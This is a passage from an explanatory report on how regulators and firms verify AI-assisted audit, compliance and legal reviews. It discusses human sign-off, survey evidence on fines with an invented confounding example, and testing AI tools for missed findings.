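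Amended audit standards require auditors to evaluate the reliability of certain electronic information that a company gives them as evidence, starting with financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). This evaluation could expose an altered bank statement, but not a breach that a model overlooked in a genuine one. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* reports that audit firms largely believe existing standards allow them to use AI, but that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

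FINRA, which regulates American brokers, is also focusing on supervision. *AI governance work is harder than firms expect, compliance leaders warn* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that FINRA leaders discussed governance, supervisory and risk-management controls for AI with financial executives at a conference.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more direct interest in completeness because it uses AI in its own reviews. Its *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by chief AI officer Flanders, lists applications to renew reactor licences and to run reactors at higher power among the documents that generative AI will help review. The plan names seven areas in which the agency will measure progress: productivity, adoption, workforce, data readiness, governance, innovation and public confidence. It does not commit the agency to measuring the share of safety issues that AI-assisted reviewers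 find, though the agency could do so under "governance".

### What does the survey of compliance teams show?

Evidence of what organisations do in practice is limited. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working. A department in that position is unlikely to know how many issues its tools miss.

The November 2026 survey that Hodge reports, in which teams that skipped checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, seems to offer stronger evidence. But staffing, for example, could produce such a result even if the checks had no effect. Suppose that 10% of poorly staffed teams and 2% of well-staffed teams receive a fine, whether or not they check AI output, and that poorly staffed teams skip the checks more often:

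| | 1,000 teams that skip checks | 1,000 teams that check |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly staffed teams | 800 | 100 |
| Well-staffed teams | 200 | 900 |
| Fines among poorly staffed teams | 80 | 10 |
| Fines among well-staffed teams | 4 | 18 |
| Total fines | 84 | 28 |

In an invented example, teams that skip checks receive three times as many fines as teams that check, but making them check would prevent none. Real checks may well prevent some fines. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar teams, establish that the checks came before the conduct that led to the fine, and separate fines involving AI from other fines.

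A team that opens only the clauses the model cited could truthfully report that it checks AI output, so even proof that checking prevents fines would not show that checking catches findings the model omitted.

### Is human sign-off enough?

Supporters of human sign-off can argue that it makes clear who must answer for the work. New York's court order applies this reasoning when it declines to require disclosure of AI use, because the signer has the same duties with or without AI. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* likewise describes the rule as codifying existing accountability. A signature still shows who is responsible after a supplier replaces its model, whereas last year's error rate may no longer apply. The signer can also choose a method that suits the matter, such as giving the model only work that a person can easily verify.

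Williams objects that a signature shows that someone has accepted responsibility, not that the review was effective. The signer can't fulfill the duty to find omissions just by reading the output, however carefully. The burden is heaviest for people without a lawyer, who must make the same certification under the model rule with no legal training.

The disagreement is partly about whether the threat of a penalty will lead signers to test for omissions. The threat probably gives them more reason to check for visible errors than for omissions, because other people are more likely to discover visible errors. If a signer expects half of all false citations to be discovered but only one in 50 omissions, and the penalty is the same for both, the expected penalty is 25 times larger for a false citation.

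Testing takes time, and a small firm may be unable to afford it for every review. But testing can work alongside professional responsibility, as it does in electronic discovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. Courts have accepted software there for over a decade on the basis of measured results. Williams attributes this partly to the fixed set of documents, which a compliance review usually has too. People can also judge a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A compliance review may not have such a standard, because a single missed breach can be unacceptable however high the recall.

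A rule could keep the signature and also require a short statement of which requirements the model checked, how much of the unflagged material a person read, and how many missed issues that person found. A small firm could still sign without reading any of the unflagged material, but its client would see that in the statement.
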